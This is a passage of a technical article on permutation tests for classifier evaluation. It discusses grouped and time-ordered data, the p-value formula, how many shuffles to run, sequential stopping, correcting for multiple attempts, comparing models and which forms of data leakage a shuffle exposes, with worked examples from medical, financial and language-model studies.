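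Later studies have found the same problem with other kinds of data. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, which used movement recordings, classifiers identified individual children with 100% accuracy under a record-wise split, and a participant-level shuffle confirmed the identity confounding. In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, a classifier for depression had an AUROC of 0.9996 when segments of the same person's brain recording could be in both training and test data, and 0.939 when they couldn't. The researchers also trained a classifier only to recognize people, then looked up the diagnosis of the person it identified, which gave a per-person AUROC of 1.000.

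### Digits, clothes and bacteria

*Beyond Perfect Scores* applies the whole-group shuffle to images of bacteria, thousands of which may come from a handful of isolates (strains grown from separate samples). The researchers propose it as a general test of trustworthiness. If a model does about as well on shuffled labels as on true ones, they conclude that it has overfitted, learned a shortcut or benefited from a data leak.

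The researchers first tried the method on handwritten digits, treating each digit as a group. Digits 0 to 4 had one label and 5 to 9 the other. They rotated the images of 0 to 4 by a chosen angle, so that the rotation was a clue to the label. They then retrained the model for each of the 252 ways to give five digits one label and five the other.

A small convolutional network was 98.5% accurate with no rotation, but the p-value was above 0.9. With a rotation of about 10°, accuracy rose to 99.7% and the p-value fell to 0.008. The researchers take the first result as a warning that high accuracy can be misleading.

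But the unrotated network had no obvious fault. It learned the shapes of the digits, which do determine whether a digit is below 5, and it classified new images correctly. It could have learned any other grouping, such as 0, 2, 5, 6 and 9 against the rest, about equally well. The accuracies in the null distribution are therefore close to 99%, and the high p-value shows only that 0 to 4 against 5 to 9 is no easier to learn than most groupings. This would matter if the network later had to classify an eleventh digit, because memorising ten shapes would not help. The same problem arises when the groups are patients or bacterial isolates, because there are always new ones. A high p-value from this test is a reason to doubt a model's predictions for new groups, but not for new cases from the same groups.

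The clothing trial was similar. The researchers gave T-shirts, trousers, pullovers, dresses and coats a red tint and left sandals, shirts, sneakers, bags and ankle boots untinted. The convolutional network's accuracy was 93.7% without the tint (p = 0.41), 97.5% with a weak tint (p = 0.024) and 100% with the strongest (p = 0.004). A small transformer, another type of neural network, gave much the same results.

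On the digits, though, the transformer's p-values varied erratically, from 0.004 at 30° to 0.336 at 45° and 0.012 at 90°. The researchers suspected that the model was too powerful for the task, and a much smaller version did give smoother results. Unstable training seems at least as likely an explanation. When they repeated the experiment five times, the original transformer's accuracy at 10° averaged 87.1% with a standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points, and its mean p-value at 30° was 0.64 instead of 0.004. If accuracy varies that much between training runs, the rank of a single run depends largely on luck. Averaging several runs for the true labels and for each shuffle would be better.

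The researchers then tested models on two real datasets, one of microscope images of bacteria and one of Raman spectra, which record how a sample scatters laser light.

| Task | Isolates in each class | Possible labelings | Smallest possible p | Accuracy | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images: resistance group (wild-type or not) | 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 72.0% | 0.31 |
| Images: Gram-positive or Gram-negative | 3 and 7 | 120 | 0.008 | 76.1% | 0.34 |
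| Images: *A. baumannii* or *K. pneumoniae* | 4 and 5 | 126 | 0.008 | 77.0% | 0.048 |
| Spectra: penicillin or meropenem group, three models | 15 in total | 6,435 | 0.0002 | 75.0% to 80.1% | 0.001 to 0.105 |
| Spectra: methicillin-resistant or susceptible *S. aureus*, three models | 2 and 3 | 10 | 0.1 | 70.4% to 80.2% | 0.8 to 1.0 |

The last task is the most questionable. Two isolates can be chosen from five in only ten ways, so p can't fall below 0.1, and the test could not have rejected the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level even if methicillin resistance had been obvious in every spectrum. The researchers nevertheless took the high p-values of all three models as agreement that the spectra contain no sign of resistance. The three results also aren't independent, because all the models used the same five isolates.

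The p-values show that the accuracies are not evidence that the models detect resistance. For the simplest model, eight of the ten labelings gave an accuracy of at least 80.2%, so most arbitrary divisions of the isolates were about as easy to learn as the real one. This also suggests that spectra from the same isolate were in both the training and the test data, because a model tested only on new isolates would be very unlikely to predict made-up labels that well.

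A more accurate model can have a higher p-value. For the first task in the table, the model without pretraining was more accurate, at 79.9%, but its p-value was 0.61, compared with 0.31 for the pretrained model. Among the penicillin and meropenem models, the most accurate had p = 0.015, while a less accurate one had p = 0.001. A more flexible model may gain as much accuracy on the shuffled labels as on the true ones.

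The smallest possible p-values in the table are too low when the classes have the same number of groups. Every labeling then has a counterpart with the positives and negatives swapped, and a retrained model should learn both equally well. With five groups in each class, the smallest p-value a tester can normally expect is therefore 2/252, or about 0.008, which appears repeatedly in the digit and clothing trials.

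### The number of groups limits the p-value

The same limit can affect the running example. Suppose the 1,000 cases come from ten sites. Two sites supplied ten positives each and no negatives, and the other eight supplied all 980 negatives. Every case at a site then has the same label, so the labels have to be shuffled between whole sites. The two positive sites can be chosen from the ten in (10 × 9)/2 = 45 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/45, or about 0.022. The result is significant at 0.05 only if the true labeling scores best or second best of the 45, and it cannot be significant at 0.01.

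The team needs more sites, because neither more records from the same ten sites nor more shuffles would change this. With two positive sites, it needs at least seven sites in total before any result can be significant at 0.05, and at least 15 for 0.01. If all the positives came from one site, it would need at least 20 sites for 0.05 and 100 for 0.01.

The sites in this example also differ in size. If a shuffle gives the positive label to two of the larger sites, about 245 cases become positive instead of 20, and the chance level of average precision rises from about 0.03 to about 0.25. The true labeling would look worse by comparison just because it has fewer positive cases. AUROC avoids most of this problem, and so does giving each site a single score, such as its average case score.

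The team also has to decide whether to retrain the model for each shuffle. If the model trained on other cases from the same ten sites, it could have learned to recognize the two positive ones, and the team could detect this only by retraining on the shuffled labels. If all ten sites were new to the model, the team can quickly score the model's existing predictions against all 45 labelings.

Shuffling works much better if the sites with positives also supplied negatives. Suppose each of the ten sites supplied 100 cases, and two of them had ten positives and 90 negatives each. The team can shuffle within sites and compute the AUROC only from pairs of cases at the same site. Although this drops the 800 negatives at the other sites, the chance standard deviation is 0.068, barely more than the 0.065 for ungrouped cases, and the threshold for significance at 0.05 is still about 0.61. The within-site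 test measures whether the model can pick out positives at a given site, which is usually what the team wants to know. It assumes that the cases within each site are independent, so it would still be invalid if one patient contributed twelve records.

### Labels ordered in time

Cases can also depend on the cases just before them. Suppose the 1,000 cases are hourly readings from one machine, and the 20 positives all come from a single fault that lasted 20 hours. If the readings rise and fall slowly, the 20 positive hours will have similar case scores. The AUROC of a useless classifier is then roughly equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so it exceeds the plain shuffle's threshold of 0.61 about 39% of the time.

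A circular shift moves all the labels forward by the same random number of hours, and labels that pass the end reappear at the beginning. The readings keep their order, and the fault stays in one piece except in the few shifts that split it between the end and the start. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) treats this as a permutation test that allows only circular shifts. A series of 1,000 hours has 1,000 possible positions, including the true one, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

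The shift is misleading if the series changes over time. Suppose the machine wears out, so that its readings drift upwards and faults become more common. A classifier that only tracks the machine's age will give the late faults high case scores, and shifting the faults to earlier hours will lower the AUROC. The p-value may be small even though the classifier can't distinguish a faulty hour from a normal one in the same week.

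Plain shuffles of a time series can also fail when neighbouring values are uncorrelated. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) considers tests for correlation between neighbouring values. Shuffling removes every kind of dependence, but a series with uncorrelated neighbours can still be dependent, for example if calm and turbulent periods alternate. The false-alarm rate can then be far from the chosen level, however long the series. *Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series* (2024) describes a partial remedy for certain statistics. Dividing them by a suitable estimate of their standard error can make a plain shuffle approximately valid for long series, but an ordinary AUROC has no such correction.

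### Eight nulls for one dataset

*Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of shuffle can matter when data are grouped, ordered in time and confounded at once. The researchers followed 2,901 US public companies over 31 quarters, using records of 71 types of corporate action, such as taking on debt, and 11 financial-statement items, such as revenue. Many of these items change slowly, so the researchers estimate that the 89,931 company-quarters are equivalent to between 3,645 and 58,452 independent observations, depending on the item.

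Experts judged which actions directly affect which items, marking 222 pairs as direct and 429 as not direct. The researchers then scored each pair by how clearly the item changed over the next four quarters at companies that took the action, compared with companies that didn't. Comparing the scores of direct and not-direct items for the same action gave an AUROC of 0.658.

They compared this figure with eight nulls of 400 shuffles each, including these:

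| What the researchers shuffled | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation | 0.658 minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experts' labels within each action, or whole action histories between companies | 0.501 | 0.031 to 0.033 | 0.157 |
| The timing of actions within each company, by at least five quarters | 0.538 | 0.027 | 0.120 |
| The timing of actions, in the circular-shift null with the highest mean | 0.556 | 0.028 | 0.102 |

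No shuffle under any null reached 0.658, so p was at most 0.0025 for each. The margin over chance, however, was about a third smaller under the last null than under the first.

Companies that take a certain action differ from those that don't, and the differences are larger for some items than for others. Direct effects are also concentrated on certain items. Together, these patterns can push direct pairs up the ranking even if the actions have no effect. A circular shift keeps the patterns in the null because it changes only when each company acts. Moving whole action histories between companies removes them, even though each history stays intact. Jonnalagedda and colleagues therefore prefer the shifts and call the other two nulls the most lenient.

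A shift also has to be long enough to separate an action from its real effect. Their score covers the next four quarters, so an action shifted by one quarter still overlaps with most of its effect. After a one-quarter shift, the AUROC was 0.627 to 0.675, about the same as with no shift. It fell to between 0.480 and 0.507 for shifts of five to eight quarters. Their main null uses only shifts of at least five quarters, which leaves 22 of the 30 possible shifts. A team with its own time series could make the same check by plotting the score against shift length.

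The null can also differ between models on the same data. Longitudinal LiNGAM, a method for inferring causes from data, had an AUROC of 0.700, compared with 0.658 for the simpler score. But when the researchers reran it on shifted data, its null averaged 0.643, so its margin over chance was only 0.057, compared with 0.120 for the simpler score. Even that margin is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best of eight ways of preparing the data using the true labels and didn't repeat that search for each shift.

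## Computing the p-value, choosing the number of shuffles and allowing for many attempts

Once the team has a set of shuffled scores that respects the structure of its data, it can compute the p-value. If b of the m shuffled scores are at least as good as the observed score, then

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

The correction in step 6 adds one to both numbers, which counts the true labels as one more arrangement alongside the m shuffled ones.

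### Why the formula adds one

If the null hypothesis is true, the true labels are another random arrangement. Leaving ties aside, the observed score is then equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 scores, so b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m. The p-value is the probability of a count of b or fewer, which covers b + 1 of the m + 1 possible outcomes and therefore equals (b + 1)/(m + 1).

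Phipson and Smyth get the same result in a way that also shows how much p varies from run to run. Imagine running infinitely many shuffles on one dataset, and let x be the share that match or beat the observed score. With only m shuffles, b follows a binomial distribution with probability x. Over all the datasets that might arise if the null hypothesis is true, x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Averaging the binomial probability over x gives

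∫₀¹ C(m, b) x<sup>b</sup> (1 − x)<sup>m−b</sup> dx = 1/(m + 1)

where C(m, b) is the number of ways to choose b shuffles out of m.

Many researchers report b/m instead. This is an unbiased estimate of x, but using it as a p-value produces too many false alarms. With 100 shuffles and a significance level of 0.05, using b/m means rejecting the null hypothesis when b is from 0 to 5. That is six of the 101 equally likely outcomes, so the false-alarm rate is 6/101, or about 0.059. Using the correct formula means rejecting only when b is 4 or less, for a rate of 5/101, or just under 0.05.

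The error is small for a single test at 0.05 but grows at stricter levels. With 100 shuffles, b/m is exactly zero about 1% of the time when there is nothing to find, so a test at the 0.001 level gives ten times too many false alarms. Phipson and Smyth describe a study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero by chance, and no correction for multiple tests could remove them, because zero is below every threshold.

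### When the formula is exact

Hemerik and Goeman (2018) proved in *Exact testing with random permutations* that the formula also requires that the shuffles the tester may draw form a mathematical group. The set must include leaving the labels alone, a shuffle that undoes each shuffle in the set, and the result of doing any two in a row. All reorderings of the 1,000 labels form a group, as do all reorderings within patients and all circular shifts.

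Hand-picked sets of shuffles often don't meet this condition. Hemerik and Goeman give the example of balanced permutations, in which each new class takes half of its cases from each old class. These produce too many false alarms, even though they look fairer than ordinary shuffles. A tester who throws away shuffles that resemble the true labels also breaks the condition. So does the study of US companies described earlier, which used only circular shifts of at least five quarters. In its series of 31 quarters, a shift of 5 followed by one of 22 is the same as shifting back by four, which the study excluded. The proof therefore doesn't cover that study's p-value, though the study's observed score was more than three standard deviations above the null mean.

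The formula is slightly too cautious when random shuffles can repeat an arrangement. In Phipson and Smyth's example, two groups of five allow 252 arrangements. If none of 100 random shuffles beats the true labels, the formula gives a p-value of 0.0099, while the exact value is 0.0080. With so few arrangements, it is better to test all of them, as in the six-case table. The running example has about 3.4 × 10<sup>41</sup> labelings, so repeats are too unlikely to matter.

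Ties count as "at least as good", which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level but can push it well below. For example, if the team counts the positives among the top 50 cases, it needs at least four for significance at 0.05, and its actual false-alarm rate is only about 1.5%. Hemerik and Goeman describe how to get exactly 5% by deciding borderline cases at random. Here, the team would always reject the null hypothesis at four or more positives and about 60% of the time at three.

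Random decisions are useful for checking a method over many simulated datasets, but few teams would want to decide at random whether their model works. Korjus, Hebart and Vicente (2016) used them for such a check in *An Efficient Data Partitioning to Improve Classification Performance While Keeping Parameters Interpretable* and found that they made little difference. In practice, software can miss a tie when scores that should be equal differ in the last decimal place, so it is safer to round the scores before comparing them.

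### How many shuffles to run

With the correct formula, a small number of shuffles doesn't cause extra false alarms. It only costs power. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so a test at 0.05 needs at least 19 shuffles and a test at 0.01 needs at least 99. (When there are few groups, the number of possible labelings sets a limit that more shuffles can't lower.)

The number of shuffles needed grows quickly with the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to allow for M tests, divides the significance level α by M, so each test needs at least M/α − 1 shuffles (Fischer, Barry and Ramdas, 2024, *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values*). For 20 tests at an overall level of 0.05, that is 399 shuffles each and 7,980 in total.

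The minimum is rarely enough, because p varies from run to run. For a given dataset, b is binomial, so the standard error of p is about √(x(1 − x)/m), where x is again the share that infinitely many shuffles would give. If x = 0.05, the standard error is 0.022 with 100 shuffles and 0.007 with 1,000. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting*, discuss the resulting resampling risk, which is the probability that the decision differs from the one that infinitely many shuffles would give. The last two columns of the table show this risk for two results that ought to be significant at 0.05:

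| Shuffles | Smallest possible p | Standard error of p if x = 0.05 | Chance of missing significance if x = 0.03 | Chance of missing significance if x = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 44% | 54% |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.022 | 18% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.007 | Under 0.1% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A thousand shuffles are enough for most purposes, and 10,000 take little computing time with a fixed-prediction null. The team should choose the number and the random seed in advance. With 100 shuffles, someone who reruns a borderline test with new seeds will soon get a p-value on the preferred side of 0.05.

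### Stopping early

The p-value formula is valid only if the number of shuffles doesn't depend on the results. If each shuffle takes an hour of training, the team will want to stop as soon as the answer is clear, but it can't simply recompute p after every shuffle and stop when p falls to 0.05, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If the null hypothesis is true and the team is willing to continue indefinitely, this practice raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to at least 6.8%.

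Julian Besag and Peter Clifford proposed a valid stopping rule in 1991. The tester chooses a number h and a maximum number of shuffles, and stops once h shuffles have matched or beaten the observed score. The p-value is then h divided by the number of shuffles run. If the test reaches the maximum first, the usual formula applies. With h = 10 and a maximum of 999, a poor model whose score is matched or beaten by 40% of shuffles needs only about 25 shuffles. A good model still needs all 999, because too few shuffles match or beat its score to stop the test early.

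Fischer and colleagues extend the rule to good models by assuming the worst about the shuffles still to come. If b of the t shuffles so far have matched or beaten the observed score, the worst case is that the next h − b all do too. The p-value would then be h/(t + h − b), which the tester can safely report at any time. With h = 10, a model that no shuffle has matched or beaten reaches 10/200 = 0.05 after 190 shuffles. For the same model, an ordinary test with 999 planned shuffles would need 950 to guarantee significance at 0.05.

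Fischer and Ramdas save more shuffles by treating the test as a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each shuffle, bets on whether the shuffle's score will fall short of the observed one. If the null hypothesis is true and b of the first t − 1 shuffles have matched or beaten the observed score, the next shuffle will match or beat it with probability (b + 1)/(t + 1). Odds based on this probability make the game fair, and a gambler in a fair game has at most a one in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The tester can therefore check the gambler's money after every shuffle and reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level if it reaches $20.

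The boldest gambler stakes everything each time on the shuffle falling short. The money grows by factors of 2, 3/2, 4/3 and so on, reaching $20 after 19 wins in a row, but a single loss wipes it out. A more careful strategy leaves the gambler with

(m + 1) × C(m, b) × q<sup>b</sup> × (1 − q)<sup>m−b</sup>

dollars after m shuffles, b of which matched or beat the observed score. The parameter q controls how boldly the gambler bets, and the recommended value for a test at 0.05 is 1/55. With this value, the money reaches $20 after 44 shuffles if none beats the observed score, and after 53 if exactly one does.

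Fischer and Ramdas tried this on a medical trial in which 18 of 32 treated patients and 5 of 21 untreated patients had a good outcome (p = 0.026). Over 1,000 runs with a limit of 5,000 shuffles each, the careful strategy always rejected the null hypothesis, using a median of 53 shuffles and a mean of 85. Besag and Clifford's rule with h = 10 and a maximum of 200 shuffles typically used all 200 and failed to reject in three runs. In simulations, the betting strategies had slightly less power, and they saved fewer shuffles at a significance level of 0.01. They also give larger p-values than the ordinary formula does for the same number of shuffles. They are worth using when each shuffle takes an hour, but not when 1,000 shuffles take a few seconds.

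### Running the expensive model only once

Freezing a large model and retraining only a small classifier can greatly reduce the computation needed for each shuffle. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to distinguish correct from incorrect medical statements using the internal activations of four language models. Computing the activations took four to six hours per model on a data-centre graphics processor, while training the full grid of probes took one to two hours on ordinary processors. Each shuffle repeats only the training. With ridge-regression probes, using Braun's stored matrix means that even retraining requires almost no computation.

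### Why a t-test on the shuffles is wrong

Some testers treat the shuffled scores as a sample of independent data and use a t-test to check whether their mean differs from the observed score. The test statistic is

t = (observed score − mean of the shuffled scores) / (standard deviation of the shuffled scores / √m)

Because of the √m, t grows with the number of shuffles. Suppose the classifier in the running example has an AUROC of 0.55. Random rankings have a mean AUROC of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.065, so they score at least 0.55 about 22% of the time. But the t statistic is about 7.7 with 100 shuffles and 24 with 1,000. The tester could therefore make p as small as desired by running more shuffles, without collecting any new cases.

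The t-test checks whether the average shuffled score equals 0.55. It almost certainly doesn't, but the team needs to know how often an individual shuffle reaches 0.55. The shuffles also add no new evidence about the model. Hemerik and Goeman note that shuffled versions of a dataset are not independent of one another under the null hypothesis, since they all rearrange the same data. A two-sample t-test that compares scores from ten training runs of the real model with 1,000 shuffled scores has the same flaw.

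Without the √m, the calculation gives the number of standard deviations between the observed score and the null mean, which is a valid measure. Here it is 0.77, regardless of how many shuffles the team runs. The team can convert it into an approximate p-value if the null distribution is close to a bell curve. This is the case for AUROC, but not for average precision with few positives.

### Reporting the size of the effect

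Even a correct p-value doesn't measure how much a model has learned, because a very weak model can produce a significant result when there are enough cases. A report should therefore also give the mean and standard deviation of the null distribution, and the excess, which is the observed score minus the null mean.

*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a score can be without its null mean. The paper audits MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images, whose creators tried to select only questions that need the image. Three models answered every question with and without its image. On 303 questions, or 20.2%, the models' average accuracy was the same either way. Without a null mean to compare it with, that figure doesn't show that a fifth of the benchmark fails to test vision.

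Much of that share is coincidence. With three models, the average accuracy on a question can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so two unrelated values often match. To find out how often, Degtiarev and colleagues shuffled the no-image results between questions 999 times, moving all three models' results together. The shuffled shares centred on 17.0%, only 3.2 percentage points below the observed 20.2%. No shuffle reached the observed share, which gives p = 1/1,000 = 0.001, the smallest value possible with 999 shuffles.

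They then repeated the analysis with each model left out in turn:

| Model left out | Excess (percentage points) | Null mean | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 17.0% | 20.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.7 | 24.1% | 27.9% |
| Ristretto-3B | 3.6 | 21.9% | 25.5% |
| gpt-5-nano | 7.7 | 26.7% | 34.4% |

The observed share depends heavily on which models are included, while the excess varies much less. The p-value was 0.001 every time, even though the excess in the last row is more than twice that in the first. Reporting "0 of 999 shuffles" next to p = 0.001 would show that the number of shuffles determined this value.

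The excess was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6), where a model might be able to answer from general knowledge, and was slightly negative for coarse visual perception. But the excess doesn't show that models can answer these questions without the image. All three models were wrong both with and without the image on 164 of the 303 questions, and all three were right without it on only 26.

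### The null of the maximum

The p-values so far assume that the team tried one model and one score. If it tries ten unrelated models that have learned nothing, the probability that at least one is significant at 0.05 is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. On average, the best of ten such models in the running example would have an AUROC of about 0.60. The best of ten would need about 0.67 to be significant at 0.05, instead of the 0.61 needed for a single model.

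The Bonferroni correction would require p to be at most 0.005 for each model. This controls false alarms but is too strict when the attempts are similar, as ten versions of one model usually are. A better method is to repeat the whole search in every shuffle and keep only the best result:

```
repeat m times:
    shuffled = random reordering of the labels
    for each attempt (model, feature set or layer):
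        compute its score with these shuffled labels
    save the best of these scores
```

The best scores saved from each repetition form the null distribution of the maximum score, and the team compares its best real score with them. Within a repetition, all attempts must use the same shuffled labels, so that similar attempts get similar scores. If the ten models are almost identical, the best shuffled score will be barely higher than the others, and the correction will be very small.

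If the attempts use different scores, such as AUROC and average precision, their raw values aren't comparable. The team can convert each value to its rank among all the results for the same score, then keep the best rank from each shuffle. It should treat the true labels as one more arrangement and rank their results in the same way.

The sleep apnea researchers mentioned earlier used the null of the maximum for their ten feature settings. With 21 patients, 21 healthy volunteers and 10,000 shuffles, they got these results:

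| Share of connections kept | Participants classified correctly | Accuracy | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 of 42 | 83.33% | 0.0001 |
| 30%, 80% and 100% | 30 of 42 | 71.43% | 0.0076 |
| The other six settings | 29 of 42 | 69.05% | 0.067 |

Coin flips would get 29 or more out of 42 right only about 1% of the time, so an accuracy of 69.05% would look significant by itself, but it isn't significant as one of ten attempts. The gap between 0.067 and 0.0076 is surprisingly wide for accuracies that differ by a single participant, but the main result doesn't depend on it. The researchers describe p as the plain share of shuffles that did at least as well, so one shuffle in 10,000 would have reached 83.33%. The corrected p-value would be 0.0002, which is just as convincing.

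This method can account only for the attempts that the team recorded. If people tried other models without recording them, the safest option is to choose a model on one part of the data and test only that model on another part. Splitting the held-out cases in half would leave ten positives for the test and raise the AUROC threshold from 0.61 to about 0.65. That is slightly lower than the 0.67 threshold for the best of ten unrelated models, but choosing between models with only ten positives is unreliable. If the attempts are similar, the null of the maximum will usually be the better choice because it uses all 20 positives.

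Korjus and colleagues propose a compromise for teams that retrain their models. The team chooses its settings by cross-validation on the first part of the data. It then cross-validates on the second part with those settings fixed, adding all of the first part to the training data in every fold. In tests on simulated data and brain recordings, this method detected real signals more often than training on the first part and testing on the second. On random data, it kept the false-alarm rate at the chosen level. However, each fold trains a different model, so the team doesn't end up with a single tested model to use.

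### Comparing the best layer with the right null

Researchers who use probes can easily choose a maximum without noticing, because a language model has dozens of layers and they often report the best one. Mishra and colleagues trained a probe on every second layer, or 13 to 17 probes per model. They used 400 medical exam questions for training, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and another 100 for testing, in four writing styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial. For each combination of model and style, they reported the layer with the highest AUROC on the test data itself.

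Probes retrained on shuffled labels had an average AUROC of 0.488 over all layers, which the paper's main text presents as a collapse to chance. But the results on real labels are for the best layer, so the fair comparison is with the best layer under shuffled labels. According to the appendix, that layer's AUROC averaged about 0.56 over the 16 combinations of model and style and reached 0.622 for one of them. A tester who expected 0.5 could mistake 0.622 for a weak but real signal.

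The main finding holds under the fairer comparison. For textbook statements, the best layer averaged 0.775 with real labels and 0.539 with shuffled ones. The evidence for clinical notes is weaker, with averages of 0.631 and 0.578. If both figures come from the same test statements, the difference is only about 0.05. The paper gives a single shuffled result for each combination, so readers can't compute a useful p-value. Repeating the shuffle 1,000 times and saving the best layer's score each time would have taken little compute with frozen activations.

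When Mishra and colleagues chose one layer per model from the textbook results alone, the average AUROC for the other three styles fell from about 0.68 to 0.615. Some of the drop may occur because different layers suit different styles, but the rest comes from having first chosen the layer on the test data. Neither comparison with shuffled labels shows that the probes detect medical truth, because the correct statements tended to be longer, and a classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten statements.

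### Comparing two models

Suppose classifier A in the running example has an AUROC of 0.64 and classifier B has 0.60. Tested separately against chance, A has p ≈ 0.016 and B has p ≈ 0.06. This doesn't show that A is better than B, because neither test compares the two.

In a direct comparison of two models, the null hypothesis is that their results on each case are interchangeable. The team keeps the true labels and tosses a coin for each case, swapping the two models' results if it lands heads. It then recomputes the difference between the models' scores. After repeating the whole procedure many times, it applies the usual p-value formula to the differences. If cases come in groups, such as twelve records from one patient, the team has to use one toss for each group.

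The calculation is simple for accuracy, because swapping changes nothing when both models are right or both are wrong. Suppose that, on 1,000 cases from a more balanced task, only A is right on 30 and only B is right on 14, so A leads by 16 cases, or 1.6 percentage points. Only those 44 cases matter, and each random swap is equivalent to a fair coin flip. The probability that at least 30 of 44 flips favour A is 0.011. If the team had no reason to expect A to be better, it should also count equally large leads for B, which gives p = 0.023.

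For AUROC, the team swaps case scores instead of right and wrong answers. It should first replace each model's case scores with their ranks, since a 0.3 from one model may not mean the same as a 0.3 from the other. The test applies only to these two trained models. To compare two training methods, the team would have to train a model with each method several times, because a lucky training run can also make one method look better.

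Choosing the largest difference among many models is another search for a maximum. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, compared 15 language models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 11 of them on three other benchmarks. Each benchmark had 2,365 questions. On ARC-Easy, they compared 105 pairs of models with and without solved examples in the prompt, for a total of 210 comparisons. They used the max-t method, which calculates how large the biggest of these differences would be by chance, measured in standard errors. A difference had to exceed 3.5 standard errors to count, compared with about 2 for a single comparison. To check the false-alarm rate, they shuffled the models' names within each question, which extends the coin toss to more than two models. In 200 shuffles per benchmark, the method found at least one false difference 5% to 7% of the time, close to the intended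 5%.

The prompts also mattered. Without solved examples, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B on ARC-Easy by 3.8 percentage points, but with two examples it lost by 16.6. Li and Ni named a winner only if the same model was clearly ahead in both settings. They also compared each model with itself, using half of its prompt variations against the other half, so any winner had to be false. Their rule produced a false winner 3.6% of the time, compared with 18.7% for averaging the two settings. A team comparing two models should therefore give both the same prompts, because adding test cases can't remove a bias caused by different prompts.

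## What a significant and a non-significant result leave open

Even when computed correctly, a small p-value shows only that the labels are related to something the model used. It doesn't show what that something is, whether the relationship will hold in other data, or whether the model is useful. A large p-value can mean that there is no signal, or that the test had too few positives to detect it.

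Kolev, Naskinova and colleagues (2026), in *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, give an example of a small p-value that means less than it seems to. They trained a test for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on the activity of ten genes in the blood of 242 patients with sepsis and 42 healthy volunteers. They then tried it on 28 patients and 25 healthy people from a different hospital. The AUROC was 1.000, and none of 1,000 label shuffles matched it (p = 0.001).

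But doctors need to know which intensive care patients have an infection, and rarely need help telling a patient with sepsis from a healthy volunteer. When the method compared patients with sepsis to 75 intensive care patients without an infection, the AUROC was only 0.73. The shuffled-label test was still significant (p = 0.004), yet at a cut-off of 0.5 the method labelled 70 of the 75 as septic. The genes may also have contributed little to the perfect score, since age and sex alone gave an AUROC of 0.884 on the same 53 people.

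### Which leaks a shuffle exposes

A leak is information about the answer that the model has during testing but wouldn't have in real use. Every leak listed below can raise the observed score. Shuffling exposes a leak only if the leak still works on the shuffled labels, because the shuffled scores then rise too. If shuffling breaks the leak, the shuffled scores stay at chance and the p-value is small, as it would be for a real signal.

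The table assumes that the tester retrains the model on every shuffle.

| Leak | What the shuffle does to it | Exposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of a case in both training and test data, each copy shuffled separately | The copies get unrelated labels, so memorising one doesn't help with the other | No |
| The same copies, always given the same new label | The model can memorise the new label and repeat it | Yes |
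| A feature that contains the true label, computed before the shuffle | The feature still matches the old labels, not the new ones | No |
| The same feature, recomputed from the shuffled labels | The feature contains the new labels | Yes |
| Keeping whichever version of the model does best on the test labels, with the choice repeated in each shuffle | The best of many lucky scores is still high | Yes |
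| A shortcut such as scanner type, with a plain shuffle | The scanner no longer predicts the label | No |
| The same shortcut, with labels shuffled only within each scanner type | The scanner predicts the new labels as well as it did the old ones | Yes |

### Duplicates

Suppose the features in the running example are useless, but 20% of the held-out positives and 20% of the held-out negatives have exact copies in the training data. A model that memorises its training cases ranks the copied positives at the top, the copied negatives at the bottom and the rest in random order. A positive-negative pair is then ordered at random only if neither case has a copy, which is true of 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs. The AUROC is therefore about 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68, and a plain shuffle gives p ≈ 0.003.

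If the shuffle gives each case and its copies the same new label, the retrained models can memorise the shuffled labels too. Their AUROCs then also average about 0.68, and p is around 0.5. Chaibub Neto and colleagues shuffle labels in the same way, but by participant instead of by set of copies. A team has to find the copies before it can shuffle them together, and it would then be simpler to delete them.

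The damage is usually smaller in practice. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, copied 20% of the test cases into the training data for eight datasets. AUROC rose by an average of 1.5 percentage points (2.6 for random forests and 0.7 for logistic regression). Several datasets already had AUROCs close to 1, which left little room for improvement. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), which covers 2,047 datasets, also reports that the effect depends on how much the model can memorise and how many cases have copies.

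Splitting the data by source doesn't guarantee that the copies stay together. Korkmaz (2026) combined 14 studies of ovarian cancer and held out one whole study at a time. Korkmaz's leak-detection package, *bioLeak*, still found 21,435 pairs of nearly identical samples split between the training and test data, although that count depends heavily on the similarity threshold.

### Features that contain the label

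A significant result can come from a feature that reveals the label. For example, a hospital record may list a drug that doctors prescribe only after making the diagnosis. Shuffling the diagnoses breaks their link with the drug, so the null falls to 0.5 even if the model is retrained on the shuffled labels.

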